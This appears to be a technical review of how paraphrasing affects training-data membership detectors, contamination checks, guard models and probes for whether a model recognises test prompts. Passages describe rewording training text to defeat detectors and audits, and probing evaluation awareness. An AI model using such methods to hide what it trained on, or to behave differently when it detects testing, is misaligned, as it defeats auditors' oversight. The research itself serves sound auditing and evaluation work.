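The model under test should not write the paraphrases, because it would tend to choose wording that it already assigns a high probability. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a study of whether models have already learned the outcomes of events they are asked to forecast, uses a separate model to reword its questions and rejects any rewrite that hints at the answer.

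### Two gates for every rewrite

A rewrite should enter the test only if it shares little wording with the original and keeps its meaning. A ceiling on BLEU limits the shared wording but doesn't check the meaning.

Choosing the rewrites with the lowest BLEU scores can increase the share that change the meaning. Suppose a model produces 100 rewrites, of which 80 keep the meaning and 20 do not. If 20% of the faithful rewrites and 60% of the unfaithful ones fall below a very low BLEU ceiling, the tester selects 16 faithful and 12 unfaithful rewrites, and the unfaithful share rises from 20% to 43%. Van Nuenen's data suggest that the risk is real but modest. Rewrites that changed the style more tended to be less similar in meaning, with a correlation of −0.26.

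A combined score can also favour a paraphrase that preserves less of the meaning. From three candidates, Ertan and colleagues choose the one with the highest value of semantic similarity minus word overlap. They measure semantic similarity with features from a separate language model, and word overlap with an average of three measures of shared words and characters. A candidate with a similarity of 0.90 and an overlap of 0.35 scores 0.55, while one with a similarity of 0.70 and an overlap of 0.10 scores 0.60. They would choose the second, although it preserves less of the meaning. Setting a minimum similarity first, then choosing the candidate with the lowest overlap, would prevent low overlap from compensating for low similarity.

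*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* applies both kinds of check. It requires a minimum embedding similarity and a low self-BLEU, which measures overlap among the rewrites. Low self-BLEU ensures variety, but one rewrite could still be close to the original in wording, so the tester should also compare each rewrite with the original.

Even short paraphrases need to be checked carefully for meaning. One of Rupa and Andy's "paraphrases" replaces a licence's opening, "Permission is hereby granted", with "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". The new version can serve as unmemorised text in a similar style, but a detector that scores it differently from the original could be responding to the reversed meaning.

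Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give a subtler example from guard models, which are classifiers that check chatbots' replies for harmful content. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos treat the two refusals as equivalent, but only the second implies that the conversation was unsafe. For their main tests, the same small language model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, so it could have missed its own mistakes. But when they checked the judge on a standard set of sentence pairs, more than 90% of the pairs it accepted as highly similar were correct.

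Both checks should apply equally to members and non-members. If the rewriter barely changes famous passages and the overlap check removes them, the remaining members may be those the model memorised least.

### Names, numbers and topic words

A rewrite can pass both checks and still share its most distinctive words with the original. The instructions that preserve meaning also preserve names, dates and technical terms, which a detector may rely on. If the detector's score stays steady after paraphrasing, a few unchanged words could be the reason. Ertan and colleagues' paraphrasing method also leaves headings, citations and code unchanged, so some passages keep whole stretches of the original text.

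To find out how much these details matter, Ertan and colleagues made a second version of their training data with the structural parts removed and facts replaced by placeholders. This version loses information, so it is no longer a paraphrase, but comparing the two versions helps show whether the signal comes from the details. Another option is to calculate the loss separately for the words that stay the same and the words that change.

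A classifier that uses only the words of a text, like the one that exposed the problem with WikiMIA, is also a useful check. Ertan and colleagues include one among their nine membership detectors.

### A probe on rewritten prompts

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) illustrates both the value of rewriting and the need for controls. Earlier studies trained probes to tell whether a prompt came from a test or an ordinary user, and took the probes' success as evidence that language models represent this difference. But test questions usually have a standard layout, such as multiple choice, and users' requests do not, so the probes may have been detecting layout instead.

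Devbunova trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for benchmark questions and for users' opening messages to a chatbot, with the lengths of the two sets matched. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the users' messages as tests. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote users' messages in two ways:

- In a benchmark layout, 94.5% of them counted as tests.
- In a formal academic tone, but without the layout, almost none did.

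The probe was responding to layout rather than tone, and probably not to the prompt's source. One objection is that a request rewritten as a multiple-choice question really is a test question. The probe also missed every conversational prompt from a dialogue test, which supports Devbunova's explanation. However, these prompts were only the opening lines of dialogues and may not have looked like tests to anyone.

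DeepSeek-V3, which did the rewriting, sometimes mistakenly filled in answers to the questions it was writing. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, so the added answers had hidden much of the effect.

Devbunova then retrained the probe with both layouts in both classes. The retrained probe mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten user messages and recognised all the conversational test prompts. This suggests that the activations contain information about more than layout, but DeepSeek-V3 had written the benchmark-style prompts for only one class, so the probe could have learned to recognise DeepSeek-V3's style. Having DeepSeek-V3 reword the real benchmark questions as well would test this.

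### What each outcome supports

A paraphrase test is informative only if the detector works on the original text. Many membership detectors barely beat guessing on pre-trained models, so paraphrasing the text can hardly lower their scores.

If paraphrasing lowers members' scores more than non-members' scores, the detector relied at least partly on memorised wording. This is not a fault in a detector of near-verbatim copying, which doesn't need to catch paraphrases, but it may be a serious one in a privacy audit. Duan and colleagues give the example of a confidential plan, "Product launch in Q2, 2025", which "Q2 2025 release" discloses just as well.

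A probe may fail on reworded text because it learned the wrong cue or because the model's activations no longer contain the information. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that a probe for models trained to give wrong answers fell to near chance on paraphrased questions, which could have either cause. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, addressed this ambiguity by training new probes on altered statements, including misspelt, reordered and translated ones. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the text grew less predictable, so the old probes were not the only cause.

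A probe whose accuracy falls only partly may still use more than the words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used questions with misleading surface cues to test probes that predict which abilities a question requires. One probe's accuracy fell from 94% on ordinary questions to 60% on these, while the accuracy of a classifier using only the words fell from 83% to 39%. The misleading cues affected the probe, but it also had information that the word-based classifier lacked.

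A detector's score can stay steady across paraphrases for reasons other than a grasp of meaning. The rewrites may be too close to the originals or keep distinctive names, or the detector may give nearly everything the same score. Pinneri and Louizos found that training guard models towards the average score of each set of paraphrases made their labels more consistent. However, this was partly because scores shifted towards "safe", and accuracy fell.

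The complementary test changes the meaning but keeps most of the wording, as Wang and colleagues did with their harmless look-alikes. If a detector responds to meaning, its score should stay the same when only the wording changes and shift when the relevant meaning changes.

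## Detectors and benchmark scores when the test text is reworded

The simplest paraphrase tests reword only the text given to the model and leave the model unchanged. Researchers first used them to find out whether membership detectors still recognise training text after it is reworded. Later studies used a change in results after rewording as evidence that a model had seen the original wording.

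### Membership detectors on reworded text

Shi and colleagues introduced WikiMIA in 2023 with a paraphrase setting, in which detectors receive ChatGPT's rewordings of its articles. They also introduced Min-k% Prob, a detector that averages the loss over only the least probable tokens in a text, such as the lowest 20%. It is based on the idea that unseen text contains more words to which the model assigns very low probability.

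Rewording the articles in WikiMIA doesn't remove the gap in dates between its members and non-members, because an article about a 2023 election is still about that election after rewording. Doing as well on the reworded articles as on the originals therefore doesn't show that a detector recognises their content.

Duan and colleagues measured how much a gap in dates between members and non-members can raise detectors' scores. They tested five detectors on Pythia 12B, first using Wikipedia members and non-members from the same period. A plain loss cutoff had an AUC of 0.516, and the best detector reached 0.579. When they replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, these figures rose to 0.680 and 0.796. A loss cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of the newer articles as members also flagged 9.8% of the older non-members, so it was largely sorting articles by date.

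Their own paraphrase test avoids this problem because the members and non-members both come from the Pile. GPT-4 reworded members from arXiv, Wikipedia and the discussion site Hacker News. One detector used the plain loss, and another subtracted a second model's loss to adjust for the text's general difficulty. The table shows how many texts each detector flagged at a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary non-members.

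| Text given to the detector | Plain loss | Loss minus second model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary non-members | 10% | 10% |
| arXiv members, 5% of tokens swapped for similar ones | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Wikipedia members, 5% of tokens swapped for similar ones | 2.3% | 8.2% |
| arXiv members, reworded by GPT-4 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Wikipedia members, reworded by GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Hacker News members, reworded by GPT-4 | 1.7% | 0.2% |

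Rewording the members changed their scores so much that both detectors classified nearly all the rewrites as non-members. Duan and colleagues describe the detectors as "noticeably insensitive" to the paraphrased members, meaning that the detectors failed to pick up that the content had been in the training data. The paper's abstract describes the same behaviour when it calls such detectors highly sensitive to small changes in a text.

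These detectors hardly worked on the original text, so the experiment can't show that rewording disabled a working detector. At a cutoff that flags 1% of non-members, the plain loss flagged only 0.7% of Wikipedia members in their original wording. The study also lacked reworded non-members, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from GPT-4's style. For Hacker News, the prompt also asked for a comment layout that differed from the training data. Still, an auditor who sets a cutoff using original texts will miss training content that appears in other words.

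### Rewording half of a passage

Ren and colleagues built a detector they call self-comparison. It relies on the sharp rise in loss when only the second half of a training passage is reworded.

An invented example shows why the original opening matters. Suppose that, after this opening, a model that was not trained on the passage gives the next original word a probability of 0.30 and a synonym 0.20. A second model that was trained on the passage might give the original word 0.65. Probabilities must add up to 1, so if those of all the other words shrink in proportion, the synonym's falls to 0.10. Replacing the original word with the synonym then raises the second model's loss by ln(0.65/0.10), or 1.87, compared with ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, for the first model.

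If the tester rewords the opening too, the new opening may no longer prompt the model to recall the memorised continuation. The synonym's probability could then return to 0.20, and in that case the loss would rise by only 1.18. In real passages the rise is even smaller, because the model has memorised few of the words strongly, and a rewriter's smoother style can lower the loss.

The full method tests a collection of texts rather than a single passage:

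1. Cut each text to 150 tokens and have the language model Gemma 2 reword the second half.
2. Calculate the average loss on the second half, in its original and reworded versions, with the original first half as context.
3. Test whether rewording raised the loss. Repeat the test with more and more texts, and record how quickly the p-value falls.
4. Do the same with a collection that the model cannot have trained on. Claim membership only if the suspect collection's p-value falls faster and ends lower, by margins fixed in advance.

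On five Pythia and GPT-Neo models, self-comparison distinguished collections of 500 texts from the Pile from collections of unseen text with an average F1 score of 0.984. An earlier method for testing collections labelled every collection as training data and scored 0.667.

The tests behind the 0.984 are not fully independent. For each model, Ren and colleagues drew 100 collections of 500 texts from each source, and they guarantee only that each source had at least 900 texts. Two random draws of 500 from a source of 900 share about 278 texts on average. Each model's score therefore comes mostly from one comparison between the Pile and one other source, such as captions from a *New Yorker* contest. The two sources differ in genre as well as membership.

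A second experiment controls for differences in genre. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Pythia 1.4B on web pages from 2024, contest captions or BBC news. Each source was the member collection in one run and the non-member collection in another, so a difference in genre could not have favoured the right answer every time. The F1 score was at least 0.995 in all three runs. This is good evidence that half-rewording detects training on a collection, at least when the training was recent. The method is less useful to an author with one article, because its performance became stable only with about 300 texts.

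### Picking out the original

In *DE-COP* (2024), Duarte, Zhao and colleagues test whether a model can recognise a passage's original wording. They give it a multiple-choice question containing the passage and three paraphrases, and ask which is the original. If the model picks the original more often for a suspect book than for unseen text, they take this as evidence that it trained on the book. The tester needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities.

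The order of the four options matters because models can favour a particular letter. The tester can correct for this by asking each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. A model that always answers "A" will then pick the original in 6 of the 24, which is the 25% expected from guessing.

Duarte and colleagues report that DE-COP did 9.6% better on average than the strongest competing method on open models. They conclude that all four model families they tested had probably been trained on copyrighted books. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reported weaker results when it applied the method to GPT-3.5, using 600 book excerpts from the BookMIA collection and paraphrases by Claude 2. DE-COP's scores were between 58 and 63 out of 100.

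A model might also recognise the original without having seen it. The three paraphrases come from one language model and share its style, so the original may be the only human-written passage of the four. The original may also resemble each paraphrase more closely than the paraphrases resemble one another, because they all derive from it.

Duarte and colleagues answer that people did poorly on the same task, so the models' high accuracy must come from training. This rules out cues that people notice, but a language model may be better than people at recognising another model's prose. Comparing the results with those for unseen books is a stronger defence. If guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a model picks the original 60% of the time for a suspect book but 45% of the time for books published after its training, only 15 of the 35 percentage points above guessing are evidence of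 training. This comparison assumes that the originals are equally easy to spot in both groups, but a nineteenth-century novel may stand out among modern paraphrases far more than a recent thriller does.

### Benchmark scores on reworded questions

Benchmark accuracy can also serve as a signal. If a model does well on a test because it memorised the questions and answers, rewording the questions should lower its score. Three studies have found such falls:

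- Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used grade-school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Mistral 7B answered questions that Qwen2.5 7B had reworded, and Qwen2.5 7B answered Mistral's rewordings.
- Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, reworded MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and gave both versions to 32 models.
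- Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms in eight language tasks and tested two OLMo and two Pythia models.

The first two studies left the answer options unchanged. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Study | Test | Models | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navarro Carranza | ARC, 599 questions | 2 | 6 to 10 points |
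| Cohen-Inger and colleagues | MMLU, 14,079 questions | 5 GPT models | 2.2 to 2.6 points |
| Ruzzetti and colleagues | LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a story passage) | 4 | 16 to 18 points |
| Ruzzetti and colleagues | PIQA (practical physical knowledge) | 4 | 12 to 15 points |
| Ruzzetti and colleagues | Subject–verb agreement | 4 | 13 to 14 points |

Cohen-Inger and colleagues report that the MMLU scores of the 27 open models fell by an average of 2.15% of the original score with one rewriting model and 1.87% with another. The 2.75% in their abstract covers only the models whose scores fell significantly.

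Whether a fall in accuracy is significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Cohen-Inger and colleagues use McNemar's test, χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of answers that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. A 6-point fall on 300 ARC questions is a net loss of 18 correct answers. If 30 answers became wrong and 12 became right, χ² would be 7.7, which is significant at the 1% level, but the 95% interval for the fall would still run from about 2 to 10 points. With over 14,000 questions, even small falls are significant, and 22 of the 27 open models had a significant fall when the first rewriting model reworded the questions.

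Cohen-Inger and colleagues also tried to vary the strength of the rewording by changing the rewriting model's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its output is. On MMLU, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the version at temperature 0.5 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the version at 1.0. The version at 1.0 was supposed to be more heavily reworded, but it stayed closer to the originals, with an average embedding similarity of 0.883, compared with 0.829 for the version at 0.5. On GPQA, a harder science test, a single model wrote every version, but raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the similarity only from 0.954 to 0.942. These comparisons therefore can't show whether heavier rewording causes larger falls in scores.

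### Faults in the reworded questions

Small falls in accuracy could come from a few bad paraphrases. Navarro Carranza read the ARC rewrites and found that some added or omitted information, but did not count them. If 5% of the rewrites became unanswerable and a model with 90% accuracy had to guess among four options on those questions, it would lose about 3 points, half the smallest fall in that study. But the program kept the original question whenever it failed to produce an acceptable rewrite, which would make the measured fall too small.

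Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked their rewrites more thoroughly. A language model compared every rewrite with its original, and people examined about 20% of the MMLU questions. The model found problems in 1–2% of the rewrites, which the researchers corrected. But two of the six examples they published still change the question. One replaces "7 divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer" with seven divided by the integer itself. In the other, the original is an unfinished sentence about a murder defendant who "will most likely be found...", and the rewrite asks for the most probable outcome, which is broader than a verdict.

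If 2% of the final rewrites were still faulty, and GPT-5-mini could only guess on those questions, it would lose 1.3 points, more than half of its 2.2-point drop. The share of faulty rewrites is unknown, and examples chosen because a model failed on them are more likely to be faulty than others.

The synonym test has a larger problem with LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. In the published example, the replacement changes that word from "registration" to "enrollment", so a model could understand the passage, answer "registration", and get no credit. Some other synonyms are odd in context, such as "The woman was collared" for "The woman was arrested". Ruzzetti and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare 50 pairs from each subtask, and it judged about 95% to have the same meaning. However, they instructed it not to count unusual words against a pair, so the check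 did not measure how natural the new questions were.

### Unfamiliar phrasing or memorised questions

One phrasing can be easier for a model than another, even when both mean exactly the same thing and the model has seen neither. Several results suggest that this explains at least part of the drops seen after rewording.

GPQA is newer than MMLU, and Cohen-Inger and colleagues expect models to have had less exposure to it. If memorisation alone caused the falls in score on reworded questions, the falls should be smaller on GPQA. But with the temperature at 0.5, Gemma 2B lost 14.9% of its score on GPQA and 1.9% on MMLU, and Llama 3B lost 9.1% and 1.1%. Qwen 4B lost about 4% on both. These results are only suggestive, since GPQA has only 546 questions, different models reworded the two tests, and Gemma 2B and Llama 3B had low scores on GPQA before the rewording.

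Cohen-Inger and colleagues also found larger falls among bigger and more accurate open models, which they interpret as a sign that these models rely more on the benchmark's phrasing. A simpler explanation is that weak models' scores have less room to fall. Llama 1B scored 28% on MMLU, only 3 points above guessing, so rewording could hardly lower its score. The five GPT models show no such pattern, and GPT-5-mini had both the highest score and the smallest relative fall.

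In the synonym test, accuracy fell by about as many percentage points on subject–verb agreement as on PIQA. A model can choose the correct verb form without having memorised the sentence, so rarer words alone can probably cause falls of this size.

Ruzzetti and colleagues tested the role of familiar wording more directly, using models with public training data. They counted how often each run of seven tokens in a test item occurs in that data and combined the counts into a popularity score. On PIQA, accuracy was up to 20% higher when the correct option's wording was relatively popular. A model can gain this kind of familiarity from training without having seen the test question.

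The study also reports that answers that went from right to wrong had much less popular wording after the change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the synonyms are generally rarer than the words they replaced. The study would need to show that popularity fell less for the answers that stayed right.

Ruzzetti and colleagues tried to predict which questions the models would answer correctly from standard measures of memorisation, including the loss on each item and the ability to complete it word for word. The predictions were about as good as assuming that the model always gets the answer right. The researchers conclude that these measures don't explain performance. That slightly overstates the result, because some measures were better than chance at ranking questions the models got right above those they got wrong. The highest AUC on COPA, a test of cause and effect, was 0.66.

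To separate memorisation from sensitivity to phrasing, a study would need to reword both old and new questions and compare how far scores fall on each, as in the control design described earlier. None of the three studies did this. A small fall would not rule out contamination, because a model trained on reworded test questions might do well on both the original and reworded versions.

### Reading a model's internal states

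He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose MemLens, a detector that examines how a model reaches its answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the intermediate result after each layer into probabilities for the next token. When the model begins its answer to a maths problem, MemLens records the probabilities of the ten digits at every layer, along with measures of how concentrated they are. A small neural network learns from these records to classify problems as contaminated or clean.

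He and colleagues observed that models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when a problem was contaminated. They argue that this signal is robust to rewording, unlike detectors based on exact completion or loss. GPT-4o-mini reworded the problems for their test, which gave these results:

| Model | Contaminated problems flagged: original | Contaminated problems flagged: reworded | Clean problems flagged: original | Clean problems flagged: reworded |
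|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 63.1% | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 89.4% | 56.2% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 63.0% | 12.8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.5% | 93.1% | 14.8% | 13.1% |

For three of the four models, MemLens flagged about a third fewer contaminated problems after rewording. For Qwen2.5 7B, translation into French lowered the share of contaminated problems flagged even further, to 20.0%. So MemLens depends on wording, although it did better than its competitors. On reworded problems for Qwen2.5 7B, the closest competitor flagged 62.6% of the contaminated problems, almost as many as MemLens, but also 45.3% of the clean ones.

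The comparison with the completion method is less fair. That method flags a problem when the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer, and He and colleagues used the same rule to choose the contaminated problems. The method was therefore bound to score 100% on the original wording, which makes its fall to 16.7% on Qwen2.5 7B look larger.

The contaminated problems used to train MemLens came from older tests and the model had answered them correctly, while the clean problems came from tests released after the model. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise older problems, or problems that the model finds easy, instead of memorised ones. A model might well settle on a digit early because the sum is simple. In one example, He and colleagues gave a model only the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry", and it answered 72 degrees. They regard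 this as a strong sign of recall, but the answer is just 360 divided by 5, and the model also answered correctly when the pentagon became a hexagon.

To test for cause and effect, He et al. fine-tuned a model on clean problems. MemLens flagged 2.2% of these problems before fine-tuning and 45.1% after 32 passes through them with the largest number of trainable weights tested. This shows that training on problems can raise the flag rate, but the model's accuracy on them also rose from 17.8% to 78.5%, so MemLens could still have been responding to correct, confident answers. He et al. did not report whether flags also rose on similar problems left out of the fine-tuning, which would help to separate the two explanations.

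The MMLU analysis has the same ambiguity. MemLens flagged 94.9% of the MMLU mathematics questions as resembling problems the model had seen, and the model was much more accurate on those than on the rest. This pattern could appear if MemLens was detecting memorisation or if it was just detecting easy questions. A better test would take old and new problems of similar difficulty, keep only those the model answers correctly, and compare how often MemLens flags each group in both the original and reworded versions.

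## Membership detectors on models trained with reworded text

Ertan and colleagues reworded the training text, whereas most paraphrase tests reword the query. They modelled a copyright dispute in which a prosecutor offers a detector's score as evidence against a developer.

### The models and the nine detectors

Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arXiv papers, Wikipedia articles, Hacker News discussions, PubMed articles and general web pages (Pile-CC) from MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile. They trained some models on the original texts and others on rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast. The detectors always received the original wording, along with comparable non-members.

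Eight of the nine detectors query the model:

- Loss uses the plain loss. Zlib divides it by the size of the text after compression, and Lowercase compares it with the loss on the same text in lower case.
- Min-K% Prob uses only the least probable tokens. Min-K%++ does the same after adjusting each token's probability for the spread of the model's predictions at that point.
- ReCall and CON-ReCall measure how the text's probability changes when other passages come before it.
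- Ratio compares the loss with that of a second model.

The ninth detector, a classifier that uses only the words of the text, had an AUC between 0.498 and 0.528, so members and non-members did not differ noticeably in vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, the other eight had an average AUC of 0.50 or 0.51 on every kind of text, so any later signal came from the fine-tuning.

### Two scores for a rewrite

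The semantic persistence score (SPS) relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The autoencoder here reads Gemma 2B. If f(s) is the list for a passage s, and the document has K prose passages, the score is the average cosine similarity between each original passage and its rewrite s′:

SPS = (1/K) × Σ f(s<sub>k</sub>)·f(s′<sub>k</sub>) / (|f(s<sub>k</sub>)| |f(s′<sub>k</sub>)|)

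The word similarity score is the average of the Jaccard overlap of the two texts' words, the share of the original's three-word runs that appear in the rewrite, and the share of its five-character runs that appear there. The lighthouse paraphrase scores about 0.08 against its original, and the sentence in which the lighthouse reopens scores about 0.72.

The rewrites in the study had average scores between 0.19 and 0.38, depending on the kind of text and the rewriter. Longer texts share more common words by chance, so these scores are not directly comparable with the single sentence's score. The scores also exclude headings, citations and other structural parts, which were left unchanged, so the training documents had more in common with the originals than the scores suggest.

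### How far detection fell

The table shows the average AUC of the eight detectors that query the model. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, while full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights. "Facts removed" refers to rewrites without structural parts, names, numbers or dates.

| Text | LoRA: original | LoRA: reworded | LoRA: facts removed | Full: original | Full: reworded | Full: facts removed |
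|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pile-CC | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Hacker News | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| PubMed | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Under LoRA, rewording the training text removed roughly half or more of the average detector's advantage over guessing. On Pile-CC, the score of the strongest detector, Ratio, fell from 0.916 to 0.681. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of Pile-CC members it caught fell from 18.5% to 3.4%.

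The results differ under full fine-tuning. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 remain, but their detailed results for the ordinary rewrites are higher, averaging 0.79 to 0.86. The Ratio detector had AUCs between 0.967 and 0.997. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified between 75% and 97% of the members, even though the fine-tuning data contained only rewrites of them.

The plain loss held up much less well than Ratio at the low false-positive rates that matter. On Pile-CC its AUC was still 0.848, but the share of members it detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 98.8% to 7.4%. Averaging over eight detectors hides this difference between them. A prosecutor can choose the best detector, so Ratio's results are a better guide than the average to what rewording conceals.

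Ertan and colleagues found a similar pattern with Pythia 6.9B. This test is less clean because Pythia had already trained on the Pile, which includes the original wording, before fine-tuning.

### Do the detectors respond to wording?

The drops in AUC show that the detectors depend heavily on wording. Ertan and colleagues go further and conclude that the signals come mostly from surface features. The results under full fine-tuning are harder to reconcile with that conclusion, because something in the rewrites still made the originals easier to predict.

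The unchanged headings, citations and names could explain much of the remaining AUC. Hacker News had the lowest word similarity of the five kinds of text, about 0.20 on average, but tied for the highest remaining AUC. Its published rewrites keep thread titles, web addresses and usernames unchanged, and the similarity score does not count them. But the model could also have learned the content of a discussion, which would make the original easier to predict.

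The version with facts removed is no longer a paraphrase. Deleting names, numbers and dates removes both distinctive wording and content, so a lower score could result from the loss of either.

Another experiment removed the facts from the original texts and kept the rest of the wording. Under full fine-tuning, the average AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.91 on Wikipedia and by even less elsewhere. Ertan and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the signal comes from the surrounding wording. But several detectors started with an AUC of almost 1.0, where changes are hard to see. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average share of Wikipedia members that the detectors caught fell from 95% to 50%, so the facts mattered more than the drop in AUC suggests.

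The study also didn't compare the models' responses to the rewrites they had trained on with their responses to similar rewrites of non-members. This comparison would be useful because text from a language model is often easy to predict, so a model may have less to learn from it and memorise it less strongly. The mismatch in wording would explain the fall if detectors did as well on the rewrites as they had on the originals, but weaker memorisation would explain some of it if they did worse.

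The nine detectors don't include every strong method either. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes one that concentrates on the tokens a model predicts wrongly. It caught 14.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. How well it performs on models trained with reworded text is an open question.

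### Did the rewrites keep the content?

The conclusion also requires that the rewrites preserve meaning. The main evidence that they do is the semantic persistence score, but that score was also used to help choose the rewrites, and such selection inflates a noisy score. If three rewrites each have a true score of 0.60 and the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured score will average about 0.64.

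The score also has no clear scale. Ertan and colleagues found that it varies with the model and layer that supply the features, and they warn against any universal cutoff. They report no baseline from unrelated texts of the same kind. Versions of arXiv papers with the facts removed averaged 0.66, while complete paraphrases of Hacker News discussions averaged 0.57, so a higher score doesn't mean that a rewrite kept more of its source.

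Within one kind of text, the score consistently ranked the complete paraphrases above the versions without facts, which makes it useful for comparing two ways of rewriting the same documents. However, the study had no human readers check whether either kind of rewrite was faithful. The published excerpts mostly read as competent paraphrases.

A second line of evidence comes from questions about the training documents. For each kind of text, GPT-4o-mini wrote 325 questions, and three language models graded the answers from 0 to 100. The reported averages were:

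| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 47.8 |
| Originals | 49.5 |
| Reworded | 52.8 |
| Reworded, facts removed | 49.1 |

The 47.8 figure seems to be an error, since the five scores behind it average 46.7. Either way, training on the actual documents raised the score by only two or three points. A test whose scores barely change when a model is trained on the documents can't show that a model trained on rewrites retained their content. Many of the questions are about concepts, fields or style, and a model can often answer these without having seen the document.

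Ertan and colleagues suggest that paraphrases scored highest because they discourage a model from fitting the exact phrasing. But two of the three graders, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, had also written training text for the reworded condition, so they may have preferred answers in a style close to their own.

Pile-CC is the exception, and its results look more like a measure of retained content. The model scored 45.1 before fine-tuning, 51.6 after training on the originals, 49.4 after training on the rewrites, and 45.2 after training on rewrites that lacked facts. By this measure, rewording preserved about two-thirds of the gain, which is reasonable evidence that some content survived, but only for one of the five kinds of text.

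### Rewording only part of the data

In *SOFT*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed rewording training texts to protect the privacy of people whose data ends up in fine-tuning sets. Their method, also called SOFT, rewords only the texts that seem most exposed to membership detectors. They report that it greatly reduces detection while keeping the model useful.

Ertan and colleagues could not reproduce this result. They found that the published code saved only part of the fine-tuned model and then loaded the original model for testing. Detectors would do little better than guessing on such a model whether or not the defence worked. With their corrected version, the average share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell only from 95% to about 85%.

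Most of the detectors that had caught nearly every member now caught about 90%, as we would expect if SOFT had reworded about a tenth of the texts and left the rest as exposed as before. But on Hacker News, SOFT protected members from Ratio better than rewording everything did. Ratio caught 90.2% of members with SOFT and 98.3% when Grok had reworded the whole set.

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* reports that SOFT had a much stronger effect, lowering the AUCs of two detectors from 0.837 and 0.703 to about 0.494. If that evaluation used the faulty code, the result has the same problem. An AUC so close to 0.5 is also surprising for a method that leaves many texts unchanged.

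### Marks that owners plant before publication

An owner can prepare for a dispute over training data by publishing text with a deliberate mark. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) use rewording as the mark. With their method, SPECTRA, the owner publishes a paraphrase and keeps the original private. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document, and a separate scoring model that was not trained on the text gives each one a Min-K%++ score. SPECTRA tends to choose a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's, so that the published text does not look like training data before any model has trained on it.

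To test a suspect model, the owner divides its score for the published version by its score for the private original, then compares this ratio with the same ratio from the scoring model. Scores are negative, and training on a text moves its score towards zero. If the scoring model gives −2.0 to each version, its ratio is 1.0. A model that trained on the published version might give it −1.8 and the original −2.1, for a ratio of 0.86. A paired t-test across all the documents then shows whether the suspect's ratios are lower on average.

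Shetty and colleagues continued training Pythia 410M on 5 billion tokens that included four small marked collections. SPECTRA detected all four, with p-values between 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>−60</sup>. When the same amount of training included unmarked documents, Min-K%++ separated individual members from non-members with AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.55.

Part of the advantage comes from testing a whole collection. Suppose training shifts each document's score by 0.18 standard deviations. A detector comparing one member with one non-member would then have an AUC of 0.55. Across 500 documents, each with its own baseline, the same average shift is four standard errors from zero and would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. The private originals supply the baseline, which removes the need to guess how predictable each document was before training.

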